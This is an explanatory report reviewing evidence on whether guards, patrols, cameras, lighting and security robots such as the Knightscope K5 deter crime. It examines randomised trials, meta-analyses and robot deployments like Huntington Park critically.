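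Suppose a thief thinks a camera is equally likely to be real or a dummy, and that a real one brings a guard half of the time. The thief then estimates the risk at 25%, above the 20% threshold, so the camera deters. Now the thief sees someone else break into a car, and no guard comes. By Bayes' rule, the thief's estimate of the chance that the camera is real falls from one half to one third, and the estimated risk falls to about 17%, so the camera no longer deters. If a guard had come, the thief would know that the camera was real and would put the risk at 50%.

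Thieves deterred by a dummy camera don't test it, so they never discover that it is fake. It stops working when somebody offends anyway, perhaps because he is drunk or hasn't noticed the camera, and others find out that nothing happened to him.

Even a well-designed policy can lead offenders to ignore warnings. If four in five warnings are bluffs, about half of the thieves who ignore three of them will not meet a guard ($0.8^3$ is 51%). Those thieves may decide that all the warnings are bluffs, even though thieves who keep ignoring them gain nothing on average.

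Cranford and colleagues found a similar problem in the online game, where almost half the players attacked on more than 95% of turns. To explain this, they built a computer model of a player who predicts the result of an attack from memories of earlier ones. The simulated player attacked after about half of warnings when its memory contained only actual results, and much more often, as people did, when its memory also contained its earlier predictions. A player who expected to win but lost still remembers expecting to win, so the loss discourages them less. Cranford and colleagues concluded that once players have successfully called a bluff, it is hard to regain their trust in the warnings.

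A bus company in northern England tried dummy cameras in the 1980s. *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism* (Poyner, 1988) describes a depot with about 80 buses, where schoolchildren were slashing seats and writing on windows. The company put working cameras on one bus in November 1985, then added a second working system and three sets of dummy cameras in August 1986. By May 1987, the depot was repairing a third as many seats as a year earlier, and damage had fallen across the whole fleet.

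The cameras were only part of the campaign. Staff used the recordings to identify children, and one father paid £25 after seeing his daughter write on a window in lipstick. Local television covered the scheme. The company also invited schoolchildren to ride on the video bus, showed them the recording and told them, falsely, that every bus had cameras.

Only about 2.5% of the buses had working cameras. Even if those cameras caught every vandal, children who knew the odds would have stopped only if getting caught was at least 39 times as bad as the vandalism was fun. They probably greatly overestimated the risk. Poyner thought the children believed most buses had cameras, or at least weren't sure which ones did, and that they might eventually learn to tell the buses apart. His study can't show how much the dummy cameras contributed, because the repair records didn't separate individual buses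 and started only after the first cameras arrived.

To test more directly whether presence alone deters crime, police in St. Louis bought three working surveillance trailers and an empty shell as a placebo. Mares and Maier, in *Mobile Surveillance Trailers in St. Louis* (2022), analysed 95 deployments over about two years and found less gunfire and theft, mostly within about 500 feet of the trailers. They concluded that the trailers' presence deterred gunfire nearby, although a single shell gives little evidence of how fake trailers compare with real ones. They also thought leaving a trailer in one place too long might weaken its effect. Wight likewise says that a unit that moves works better than one that doesn't. Moving a trailer could help by giving thieves less time to find out whether anybody responds, but it costs money and leaves the previous site without one.

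## What trials of guards, patrols, cameras and lighting found

The bus company changed several things at once, and the police in St. Louis had only one fake trailer, so neither could isolate the effect of presence. Larger studies compare many places that got extra guards, patrols or cameras with similar places that didn't. In the best of these studies, researchers chose at random which places got them, so chance is the main other explanation for any difference. None of the studies below tested robots, but some tested guards or cameras that could do very little to stop an offence.

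### Guards with no power of arrest

Evidence on private guards used to be very limited. Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017), in *'Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence'*, cite a review that found only three studies that focused directly on guards, all in car parks and none randomised. Vehicle theft fell in the Basingstoke and Vancouver studies, which each compared one site with three others. In Rotterdam the guards made no significant difference.

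Their own trial covered 41 railway stations in South West England for six months in 2016. At 21 randomly chosen stations, managers asked guards to make visible 15-minute visits, as often as possible, to the spots with the most past crime. The guards wore uniforms but carried no weapons and could not detain anyone. At the other 20 stations, guards carried on as usual, mostly responding to incidents. Hand-held trackers recorded 2,834 visits in the first group and 1,415 in the second, so the trial compared more guarding with less, not with none. The visits averaged only about four minutes.

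The paper's abstract reports a statistically significant 16% fall in crimes reported by victims and witnesses across the whole station, but the detailed results are weaker. After adjustment for earlier crime, stations with extra patrols averaged 36.3 such crimes, 9% fewer than the average of 40.1 at the other stations. The 95% confidence interval runs from an 18% fall to a 1% rise, so the difference is not quite statistically significant.

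Unexpectedly, the fall was larger in the parts of the stations that guards had no special instructions to patrol. Victims reported about 21% fewer crimes there, but only 1% fewer at the spots guards were told to patrol. Ariel and colleagues think offenders couldn't tell where the patrols began and ended, so the whole station seemed risky. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why reported crime barely fell at the patrolled spots.

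Chance is a plausible alternative explanation because the two groups started out so different. Stations in the extra-patrol group had averaged 47.7 victim-reported crimes in the same months a year earlier, against 25.7 in the control group, and a few busy stations probably account for much of that gap. Crime then rose in both groups, by 7% with the extra patrols and 43% without. Some of the control group's rise may have been a return to normal after a quiet year. The monthly figures are some evidence that the guards had an effect, since the two groups' crime trends differed most in April and May, when the difference in patrols was also greatest. By August the control stations were getting slightly more patrol time than the extra-patrol stations.

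Crimes that the police found for themselves, such as drug possession and ticket fraud, were instead more common where guards made extra patrols. At the spots with the most past crime, police found about two per station with extra patrols and about one at the other stations. The gap was bigger in the guards' own logs, which recorded 16.5 public order incidents per ten million passengers at the extra-patrol stations and 6.9 elsewhere. Guards who spend more time looking for trouble probably record more of it, and a manager who read only those logs could mistake the extra recording for extra disorder. Similarly, *Routinising Police-Security Collaborations* (2024) found that crime recording went up when police and guards at British stations began to work together routinely. Reports from victims are a better measure of deterrence, though a visible guard may also make victims more likely to report.

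A second trial supports part of the first. In *Private security for curbing unwanted sexual behaviours in train stations* (2025, results first appeared in 2024), Ariel, Langton and colleagues randomly divided 51 stations in England and Wales with a history of such behaviour. About half got more security staff, who approached possible victims and tried to prevent incidents. Reports of unwanted sexual behaviour and of violence both fell significantly, while other incidents did not change.

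The first trial had also found 31% fewer offences against the person, so both trials found a reduction in violence. The first trial also found a 22% fall in theft. The second found no such fall, although its category of other incidents could include one. This may be because staff in the second trial had little time left for other kinds of crime. They also did much more than stand in view, so the trial is better evidence for attentive guards than for presence alone.

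### Police patrols, and the hours after they leave

Trials of police patrols show how long the deterrent effect lasts after officers leave. They don't test whether presence alone deters crime, because police officers can also arrest people.

*General deterrent effects of police patrol in crime "hot spots"* (Sherman and Weisburd, 1995) reports the first big randomised test, which took place in Minneapolis. For a year, officers roughly doubled their presence at 55 of 110 small clusters of addresses that generated many calls to the police. Calls about crime fell by between 6% and 13% relative to the other clusters. Over 7,542 hours, observers saw half as much disorder in the clusters with extra patrols as in the others.

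The estimates range from 6% to 13% partly because the trial ran into problems partway through. According to CrimeSolutions' *Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment*, a profile on a US Justice Department website, summer holidays and a surge in calls disrupted the difference in patrols between the groups. A new dispatch computer then corrupted some of the autumn data. Sherman and Weisburd analysed four periods and judged the one ending on 31 July to be the fairest test. That choice leaves room for doubt, but even the smallest estimate was a reduction.

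Ariel, Sherman and Newton (2020), in *Testing hot-spots police patrols against no-treatment controls*, argued that most such trials understate the effect of patrols because the control areas have police too. They studied London Underground platforms, which had never had regular patrols. Pairs of officers visited 57 of the 115 highest-crime platforms for 15 minutes at a time, four times a day, four days a week, for six months. They visited the platforms in an unpredictable order and left by train.

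Police received 2,817 calls from the patrolled platforms and 3,549 from the others. *Police platform patrols create 'phantom effect' that cuts crime in London Underground* (2020), a Cambridge University press release, presents this as a 21% reduction. But the patrolled platforms also had fewer calls in the same months a year earlier, 2,834 compared with 3,218, according to CrimeSolutions. If those figures cover the same areas, calls stayed about level where police patrolled and rose 10% elsewhere, a relative reduction of about 10%.

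The finding that attracted the most attention is that 97% of the reduction came when the police weren't there. Four hours of patrol is only 2.4% of the week, so a reduction spread evenly over every hour would also happen almost entirely in their absence. Calls fell significantly outside patrol hours, even on the three days a week with no patrols. This wide spread suggests that the deterrent effect of a patrol lasted for days.

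Recorded crimes give weaker support. They fell in every comparison, but CrimeSolutions lists a significant effect only on patrol days, during the hours without patrols. There was no sign that offences had moved nearby. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from a policing research centre at George Mason University, reports the largest effect in the areas around the patrolled platforms during patrol times. If so, officers deterred people who never saw them on the platform.

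A comparable trial at London bus stops, however, found no significant difference in victim-reported crime within 50 metres of the stops, according to its CrimeSolutions profile. In their paper on guards, Ariel and colleagues blame the regimented timing of the visits, which let offenders work out when the police would come. They believe unpredictable visits made the difference at railway stations. This explanation fits the theory of bluffing well, but nobody designed the two trials to compare timetables, and a bus stop on an open street differs from an underground platform in many other ways.

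Police in Fortaleza, Brazil, also made short, irregular visits to small areas. Carvalho (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, used GPS records of 3,423 brief crackdowns in 2012 and 2013 and estimated that each reduced violent crime nearby by 35% on average. Crime rose 6% straight after the police left, but fell again after two or three days, cancelling out the rise. He found no displacement within 1.5 kilometres. The police chose the places and times themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. The delayed fall is hard to explain, since fear of the police would presumably be greatest just after a visit.

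Patrols can lose their effect even while they continue. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues reanalyzed data from an experiment with foot patrols in violent parts of Philadelphia. In areas that officers patrolled for 22 weeks, the deterrent effect shrank over time, and the researchers found no residual deterrence after the patrols ended. The residual deterrence found in London therefore hasn't been replicated everywhere.

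*Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* describes a later Philadelphia trial of three tactics in 81 small, violent areas. The tactics were foot patrol, efforts to solve local problems, and close attention to known repeat offenders. Each had a group of 27 areas, of which 20 chosen at random got the tactic and seven served as controls. Violent crime fell by 42% where police concentrated on repeat offenders. Foot patrol, the tactic closest to simple presence, did not reduce it significantly.

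### Forty years of camera studies

Hundreds of towns have installed cameras, but few chose at random which areas would get them. Most evaluations compare the change in crime after installation in one area with the change in a similar area that had no cameras. Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas published the largest review in 2019, pooling 76 evaluations.

Their measure is the relative effect size. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of crimes before and after in the area with cameras, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers in the comparison area, then

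$$\text{RES} = \frac{a \times d}{b \times c}.$$

If crime falls from 100 to 88 where there are cameras and stays at 100 where there are none, the relative effect size (RES) is $100/88$, or 1.14, which is the average in the review. Values above 1 mean that crime fell relative to areas without cameras, and the size of that fall is $1 - 1/\text{RES}$. The figures below come from *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023), which summarises the review for a British charity that works on youth violence. The last column applies the formula to them.

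| Evaluations pooled | Number | Relative effect size (95% interval) | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.22) | 12% |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05 to 2.39) | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 1.26 (1.12 to 1.41) | 21% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.34) | 14% |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16) | 5% |
| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | 8% |
| Cameras plus one other measure | 26 | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.18) | 7% |
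| Cameras plus several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22 to 1.88) | 34% |

The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a guide for British police since updated with the 2019 review, reports a 13% fall in crime overall and a 12% fall in residential areas, the latter based on 16 studies. In town and city centres, the most common setting, 33 studies together showed no significant effect. Seven of those found that crime fell and three that it rose. Cameras on public transport also had no significant effect, but only four studies covered them.

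The 37% fall in car parks is the best result and also the least certain, with an interval from 5% to 58%. In an earlier version of the review, *Public area CCTV and crime prevention*, Welsh and Farrington (2009) put the fall at 51%, so the estimate has shrunk as studies have accumulated. In *Surveillance cameras and crime*, Alexandrie accepted only randomised trials and natural experiments, where something unrelated to crime decided who got cameras. He found that crime fell by about a quarter on streets and in city subway stations but did not fall in parking facilities. He had only a handful of studies, but his result is a good reason not to assume that cameras will cut crime in a parking lot by 37%.

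Schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as lighting, fences or guards, reduced crime by about a third. Cameras alone reduced it by 8%, and the confidence interval just includes no effect. Nobody can tell from this whether the cameras made the other measures work better or the other measures produced most of the reduction.

For a machine that nobody watches, the most relevant comparison is between active schemes, in which someone watches live video, and passive schemes, which only record. Active schemes had an effect size of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.27), a 15% fall in crime. Passive schemes had an effect size of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.08), with the interval running from a 5% rise to a 7% fall. The difference was statistically significant.

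This result may mean that cameras need people watching them, as many conclude, but the active and passive schemes also differed in location. Of the 54 active schemes, 30 were British, and the review found no passive schemes in Britain. British schemes had larger effects than those elsewhere, and the review found no significant effect in the United States, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. So the larger effects of active schemes could be partly due to their location, or the larger effects in Britain could be partly due to active monitoring.

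Displacement was less common than critics of cameras expected, with only 6 of the 50 studies that tested for it reporting any. But a small study can easily miss displacement, because car thefts that move from one street may be spread thinly over ten others.

The College of Policing and Gaffney and colleagues disagree about how far to trust the review by Piza and his co-authors. The College rates its evidence as strong because the search was thorough and the statistics were sound. Gaffney and colleagues rate its quality as low, mainly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each study or list the studies' details. They also point out that results varied far more than chance would produce. That variation matters more to a buyer than the rating does, since crime rose at some sites and the average reduction of 12% is therefore a poor guide to any particular site.

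### Cameras that hardly anyone watches

A camera rollout in Medellín, Colombia, came close to being an unplanned test of whether the mere presence of cameras deters crime. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020) studied 448 police cameras that the city installed between May 2013 and April 2015. Officials had picked 587 sites at the start without ranking them, and permits and logistics determined which got cameras first. This let the researchers compare places that already had a camera with similar places still waiting for one.

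The city hired no one to watch the new cameras. Twelve operators were on duty at a time throughout, so the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69, and the already low chance that someone was watching the right screen during a crime fell further. Yet reported crime near the new cameras fell by 19%, with violent crime down 26% and property crime down 17%. Arrests showed no clear change in the preferred analysis, and Gómez and colleagues concluded that the cameras had worked by deterring people.

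The percentages represent small numbers of crimes. There were 0.011 fewer crime reports a month in each 70-by-70-metre square. A camera could see about 120 metres in every direction, an area of roughly nine squares, so each camera prevented a little over one reported crime a year if the cameras' views didn't overlap.

The effect grew over the two years, though it should have faded if offenders had been learning that nobody was watching. Perhaps they couldn't find out, since the operators sat in a control room and a thief who got away couldn't know whether he had been lucky. The police were also getting new GPS systems and strategic centres at the time, and offenders may have seen the cameras as part of a general improvement in policing. Gómez and colleagues compared places within the same district to allow for such changes, but that would not remove any effect the changes had on how threatening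 the cameras looked.

They found no significant displacement of crime between 120 and 300 metres away, though they warn that their test was weak. Results differ in other cities. They report that cameras in Stockholm reduced crime in central subway stations by 25%, but most of the property crime moved outside. In Montevideo, crime fell by about 20% and neighbouring areas also benefited.

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Police-monitored CCTV cameras in Newark, NJ* lists two early evaluations of the New Jersey city's cameras, one that found no significant effects and one that found fewer vehicle thefts. *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2025) followed the cameras for 11 years. After a smaller fall that just missed significance, car theft fell significantly only in the third and fourth years, and the effect later wore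 off.

They suggest that offenders needed time to notice the cameras and later got used to them. Robbery may have moved to nearby areas in the first two years, and theft from cars in the last three, though neither result was statistically significant. The study tested several crimes over several periods, so one clear success could be luck. But both Newark and Medellín saw stronger effects after a delay, so the first few months may be a poor guide to how well a new device works.

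A much larger study, *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compared Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019 and found that crime fell faster where cameras were denser, especially crimes committed in public view. Because cities with more crime might buy more cameras, Ma and colleagues used the presence of local camera manufacturers, which encouraged cities to install more cameras for reasons other than crime. This method fails if cities with an electronics industry were getting safer anyway. The Chinese state also has a great capacity to find and punish people, so the result is better evidence about cameras backed by a strong response than about cameras alone.

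### Lights, staring eyes and police cut-outs

Street lighting cannot respond to a crime, though it helps other people see what is happening. *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports the best trial. New York City put temporary light towers in a random half of about 80 public housing developments from March to August 2016. Serious outdoor crime at night fell by at least 36%, after allowing for any that had moved nearby. A three-year follow-up found about the same reduction.

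This effect was larger and lasted longer than that of most cameras, but it doesn't show that an inert object can frighten people. Light makes a robber easier for residents and passing police to recognise, so it probably raised the real risk of arrest as well as the apparent one. The towers were extremely bright, so ordinary lamps might do less.

Signs with watching eyes are a purer test of deterrence. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *"Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You"*, put up pictures of staring eyes with a warning to thieves at three bicycle racks on a British university campus. Over the next year, thefts fell by 62% at those racks and rose by 65% at the racks without signs. The thieves seem to have believed the signs and moved to other racks, which helped the owner of the protected racks but gave the campus as a whole almost no benefit.

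Laboratory and field experiments with pictures of eyes have had mixed results. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do "watching eyes" influence antisocial behavior?*, pooled 15 experiments and found that the pictures reduced bad behaviour such as littering and theft by about 35%. But Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) pooled the studies of generosity, where the idea first became popular, and found no effect. The pictures may discourage misconduct without making people more generous. The positive result comes from small studies of minor misconduct, so it is weak evidence that pictures of eyes would deter a car thief.

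Police forces have also used life-size cut-outs of officers. Simpson, McCutcheon and Lal (2020), in *Reducing speeding via inanimate police presence*, tested one beside a road in Canada and found that drivers slowed down. A driver has only a second or two to decide whether the officer is real, and braking takes little effort, but a thief in a parking lot can watch long enough to notice that the officer never moves. Ariel and colleagues remark in their paper on guards that even parked, empty police cars deter crime, but they give no evidence for it.

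### From guards and cameras to machines

Like patrol robots, the guards at the English stations could not arrest anybody, so those trials support the idea that a uniform, or something like one, can deter without force. But the guards could call the police, who patrolled the same stations and could make arrests. Every station in the first trial also had cameras already, so any crime the guards prevented there was crime the cameras had failed to prevent. A robot that is in effect a moving camera might therefore add much less than a guard.

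Crime fell by 19% in Medellín but by only about 2% under the passive schemes in the review, so the two results imply very different effects for a machine with no staff behind it. The most likely reason for the gap is that offenders in Medellín believed somebody was watching, but no study measured those beliefs, so this is a guess. If so, the same machine could succeed in one place and fail in another depending on what people nearby had heard about it. A fair test would put identical machines at many sites and randomly decide which of them had guards on call. The closest trial so far, in Newark, paired camera operators with their own patrol cars.

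If unpredictable visits explain why patrols worked on the Underground but not at bus stops, a robot that follows a set path would probably do little to deter thieves, who can learn its route and see when it is at the far end of the lot. It could still deter people who don't plan, but cameras have had little effect on violence, which is often unplanned. Guards did seem to reduce violence, perhaps because a person can step in or talk someone down.

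A buyer can't easily find out whether a machine reduces crime by installing it and counting crimes. Suppose it reduces crime by 13%, about the average for cameras. If crimes occur independently of one another, the buyer would need to count about 870 crimes before installation, then keep counting for an equally long period afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a site with 20 crimes a year before installation, each period would last more than four decades.

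## Security robots: how they work and what deployments showed

A patrol robot automates the first part of a guard's job. It moves around a site, detects people and reports them, but a human still has to interpret each report and go to the scene. American cities and companies have tried these robots for about a decade, often in pilots that measured very little.

### How the K5 patrols

Before a robot starts work at a new site, Knightscope surveys the place, chooses a spot for the charging dock and checks the phone signal, according to Donaldson's trade-magazine profile, *Knightscope K5 robot*. Installation and debugging can take three to five days each. The robot then follows its set route and recharges itself at the dock. Clients can change the patrol schedule from a web browser.

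The K5 navigates using lidar (which measures distances with laser light), sonar, and sensors that track its own movement. Software turns the readings into a map and locates the robot on it. The robot can steer around people and cars, but it needs smooth ground and can't climb stairs.

The K5's top speed is 3 miles per hour, or about 80 metres a minute. Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, has one in a 23-acre park. If the park were square, the robot would take about 15 minutes to circle its edge, which would give a vandal plenty of time to act after it passed.

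As the K5 moves, its software can flag a person in a restricted area, a licence plate or an unusually hot object. Donaldson's description of the K5 as fully autonomous is fair for its driving, but the software can't reliably tell whether someone is committing a crime or has a good reason to be there. For example, a man leaning into a car at 2 a.m. may own it. The robot therefore first hands over to a human right after detection.

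The contract determines who takes over. Police clients can send the robot's video to emergency dispatchers or to particular officers. Apartment complexes and other private clients often can't watch the video all day, so Knightscope offers its own analysts around the clock.

The robot can play a recorded warning by itself, or a supervisor can type a message for it to speak. A typed message can mention a detail such as the trespasser's red jacket, which shows that somebody is watching, whereas a recording may have been triggered automatically.

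If the trespasser stays, guards or police have to travel to the site. The company's co-founder, Stacy Stephens, told Donaldson that a robot could drive towards a gunshot so that officers could look through its cameras on their way. The officers would be safer and better informed, but they wouldn't arrive sooner.

People on the site can also request help by pressing a button on the robot, which calls a number the client has chosen. In October 2019 a woman in Huntington Park pressed it to report a fistfight, but no help came. The police chief said the button had not yet been connected to his department, although the robot had been patrolling since June, according to the AI Incident Database. The robot continued through the park, stopping to display messages about keeping the park clean. Someone called 911 on a mobile phone, and one woman went to hospital with a head injury.

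The robots have also failed to navigate safely. In 2016 a K5 at a Californian shopping centre ran over a toddler's foot. The next year another K5 failed to detect some steps and fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C.

### Sidewalk robots and robot dogs

The Oregon company Daxbot makes a smaller patrol robot, about three feet tall, with digital eyes that can turn into hearts. It hands over to a person sooner than the K5 has to. According to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026), live monitoring begins whenever the robot detects someone. A Daxbot employee in another town decides whether that person is getting into a car or breaking into it. The robot moves on unless the employee decides it is a break-in and calls 911 or a human guard, who has to leave a patrol elsewhere.

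Daxbot's *City of Salem Dax Patrol* says its robots take randomised routes, which should make them less predictable than robots on a fixed path.

The New York Police Department's Digidog is a 70-pound robot dog from Boston Dynamics that can climb stairs. An operator at the scene controls it manually. The department's policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), bans its use for routine patrol and surveillance. Officers send it into dangerous places, such as a building where a suspect has barricaded himself, so that they don't have to go in first.

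The ban also makes sense for safety because few subway stations have enough spare room for people to keep a safe distance from the machine. People should stay at least two metres away while it is working, according to the manufacturer's guide cited in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024).

### What happened to 21 deployments

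Proof News compiled a list of 21 deployments since 2015 by contacting contract holders and searching news articles. At least 13 had ended by 2026, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which Proof News co-published. Knightscope had won the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

Thirteen out of 21 is 62%, but that isn't a failure rate. The list covers only a fraction of the market, since Knightscope alone had 52 machines at 23 clients at the end of 2020, according to a 2021 NBC News investigation that a forum user reposted (UltraTaco, in *autonomous security robots roaming the streets*). Some deployments were short pilots that might have ended even if they had gone well, and embarrassing deployments are more likely to make the news.

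Stephens told NBC that Knightscope kept 85% of its clients. If he meant 85% a year, about 62% of clients would leave within six years, which is consistent with the Proof News count. Clients leave for many reasons, so a cancellation is weak evidence about crime, and the details of individual deployments are more useful.

New York's police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station in late 2023. It patrolled one passageway from midnight to 6 a.m. and couldn't leave the mezzanine because of the stairs, according to WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024). Sommerfeldt's *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* reports that two officers had to accompany it at all times. Mayor Eric Adams suggested that the officers were there to stop people vandalising it.

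The pilot could not show whether the robot deterred anyone, because a thief who saw the robot also saw the two police officers escorting it. Adams said the officers would no longer be needed after the pilot, but the robot went into storage in December with months left on its contract. The New York City Department of Investigation asked the police for information about the results and received no documents. The police said they had no plans to use the robot again.

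**San Antonio.** The city's airport gave its K5 an easily checked job, answering door alarms in a staff-only area. The city council approved the lease in February 2024, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024). Many alarms were false, but federal rules required a response to each one. The robot was supposed to go to the door and point its cameras at the person's badge, so an employee in the command centre could decide whether the person was allowed there.

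Knightscope announced that the airport had received its robot, but the airport turned down the lease after a one-month test. A spokesperson told Proof News that the robot struggled with scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and didn't respond efficiently to alarms. Knutsson also reports trouble with the camera's focus and the live video and audio. The airport found these problems quickly because they were easy to see, unlike a failure to deter thieves.

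A K5 robot called DubBot patrolled a parking garage in the Ohio suburb of Dublin from 25 July 2025 to 12 May 2026. It identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests or tickets, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). The city sent it back, saying it "did not fully meet our operational needs". A second robot, meant for a park, never went into service.

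The zeros would have been the same whether the robot deterred every incident or had no effect in a garage where little happened anyway. Crime reports from the garage before and during the pilot might have helped show which was true, but Knutsson says the city collected no other performance measures. The city also added gate arms and mirrors to the garage, which would complicate any comparison.

**Salem, Oregon,** wanted to stop reckless driving, trespassing and parties in a downtown garage. From 2 February 2026, two Daxbots patrolled it from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m., with a third as a spare. Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage* reports that early in the trial Daxbot's staff had not yet called guards or the police. The company's salesperson said the robots' whole purpose was to reduce calls. As in Dublin, though, the lack of calls could have meant either success or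 failure.

The pilot ended in April, and the city said there was no more money for robot security. A police sergeant later told Proof News that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" since the pilot ended. It was unclear whether traffic-calming devices or a lasting effect of the robots was responsible. The devices seem more likely, because the residual effect of police patrols on the London Underground seemed to last days, not months. The city had also said that earlier changes, including speed bumps, reduced some of the trouble.

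A video that Adam Pioth posted shows a Daxbot at a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, ordering an onlooker to leave. The onlooker treats the warning as a game and outwits the robot. The television show *America's Funniest Home Videos* aired the clip. Pioth visited the robots often, and at some point before they disappeared he noticed that they had stopped shouting that he was trespassing. He told Proof News that they would "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow".

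Pioth wasn't a thief, but a thief who ignored a warning and saw nothing happen could learn the same lesson. In the two experiments described earlier, robots discouraged misbehaviour less than people did. Those results are only indirect evidence about spoken warnings, because no security robot ordered anyone to leave in either experiment.

### Replies and criticism

Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, declined to answer Proof News's questions about the ended programmes. He wrote that technology can't do everything and neither can people, "but the combination can be very powerful". In 2026 Knightscope announced that it had bought Event Risk, which supplies human guards, so it can now sell a human response along with its robots. Daxbot did not answer questions about why its contracts in Salem and Tempe had ended.

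Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI can't handle the ambiguous situations guards face every day and can perform "miserably" in situations its training data didn't cover. Her criticism is best applied to the robots already in use, since newer AI may be much better at understanding what a camera sees. But few of the problems above came from misunderstanding a scene. Better AI might have read the badges in San Antonio, but it would not have enabled the K5 to climb the stairs at Times Square or solved Salem's lack of funding.

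The law professor Andrew Ferguson called the robots "a form of security theater, more optics than results", though he accepts that their visible cameras can sometimes deter crime. He is right that buyers have few results to show, but most never measured whether crime fell. Hayward, a Californian city, used a K5 in a parking garage from 2018. It planned to study local crime statistics only if it renewed the contract, and it did not renew. The city got clear video of a man knocking the robot over, but nobody was arrested.

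### The figures from Huntington Park

Knightscope's best-known evidence comes from Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, where police deployed a K5 in June 2019. Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces an analysis that the police gave the city council. The analysis compares June to December 2018, before the robot, with the same months of 2019. The last column below adds 95% confidence intervals, which assume that incidents happen independently.

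| Police records for the park | 2018 | 2019 | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 277 | 249 | −10% | −24% to +7% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% | −66% to −13% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% | −42% to +180% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% | −78% to −54% |

The fall in crime reports is too large to dismiss as chance on these assumptions. The standard error of the logarithm of 26/48 is $\sqrt{1/48 + 1/26}$, or about 0.24, so the 95% interval runs from a 66% fall to a 13% fall. But incidents often come in clusters, as when one group breaks into several cars in a night. If clustering doubled the variance, the interval would run from a 72% fall to a 6% rise.

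The 27% increase in arrests amounts to just three more arrests. When NBC asked the police chief, Cosme Lozano, about arrests the robot had led to in its first two years, he said there hadn't been many. His example was people vandalising the robot, which had happened twice.

Citations fell the most, but officers decide when to write them, so the drop could mean that visitors behaved better or that officers wrote fewer citations for the same behaviour.

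The total is also hard to interpret because it includes activity that officers started themselves, although the police analysis and Knightscope's press release both describe the 10% drop as a reduction in "calls for service". Crime reports, arrests and citations together fell by 101, while the total fell by only 28. Other kinds of entry must therefore have increased, from 98 to 171 if none of the categories overlap. Without knowing what those entries were, nobody can tell whether the park needed less policing overall.

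Even if the fall in crime was real, the robot may not have caused it. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low figure to be followed by one closer to average. Suppose a city has ten parks, each averaging 37 crime reports over seven months, and the counts vary only by chance. The worst park in a given year will have about 46 reports on average. If the city puts a robot there, it should expect about 37 the next year, a 20% fall, even if the robot does nothing.

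Huntington Park chose its robot after residents complained about safety in the park, so 2018 may have been a bad year for crime there. The analysis doesn't include earlier years, which could settle this, or other parks, which could show whether crime was falling across the city. It also doesn't cover whether police changed their patrols or the park made other improvements.

Knightscope's release describes the robot as "fully operational" during the 2019 period, although its emergency button still wasn't connected to the police that October. Lozano told NBC that police couldn't watch the live video constantly because it would use up their monthly data allowance. If the robot reduced crime, it probably did so mainly by being seen. Monthly counts could show whether the effect faded after news spread that the button didn't work, but the published figures are only totals.

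Lozano saw "no downside" in the robot, and Donaldson reports that the city's police signed up for a sixth year.

### Las Vegas and the unnamed clients

Knightscope's other named success is Liberty Village, a complex of about 1,000 apartments in Las Vegas. Its manager told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the complex had ranked in the top three apartment complexes in the northeast of the city for 911 calls and was no longer in the top ten. Knightscope repeats the claim on its website but attributes it to a police officer, Aden Ocampo-Gomez. He confirmed to NBC that the complex had left the top ten, but added, "I cannot say it was due to the robot."

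NBC Bay Area reports that the owner introduced the robot alongside a broader programme to reduce crime. The owner's spokeswoman said there had been no dramatic change since the robot arrived in January 2021, though she thought it helped keep the place safe.

A ranking is a poor measure of crime because a complex can drop from third place to eleventh just because calls rose at eight others. The owner also chose one of the worst complexes in the area, so regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement.

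Knightscope publishes more dramatic numbers from clients it doesn't name. One commercial property reportedly went from 20 incidents a month to one in a year. Another client had one or two vehicle break-ins a week before the robot arrived and none in the ten months after. Chance can't plausibly explain these changes, since even one break-in a week would mean about 43 over ten months.

If a robot alone caused either change, it was far more effective than the average camera in the trials. But the company picked these cases from all its clients, and it gives too little detail to rule out other causes, such as new fences, extra guards or the imprisonment of a prolific thief. Stephens told NBC that nearly all clients want the details of crimes kept private. In many of the other successes on the page, recordings helped the police or defeated an insurance claim, and a well-placed fixed camera could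 have made the same recordings.

### What a fair test would need

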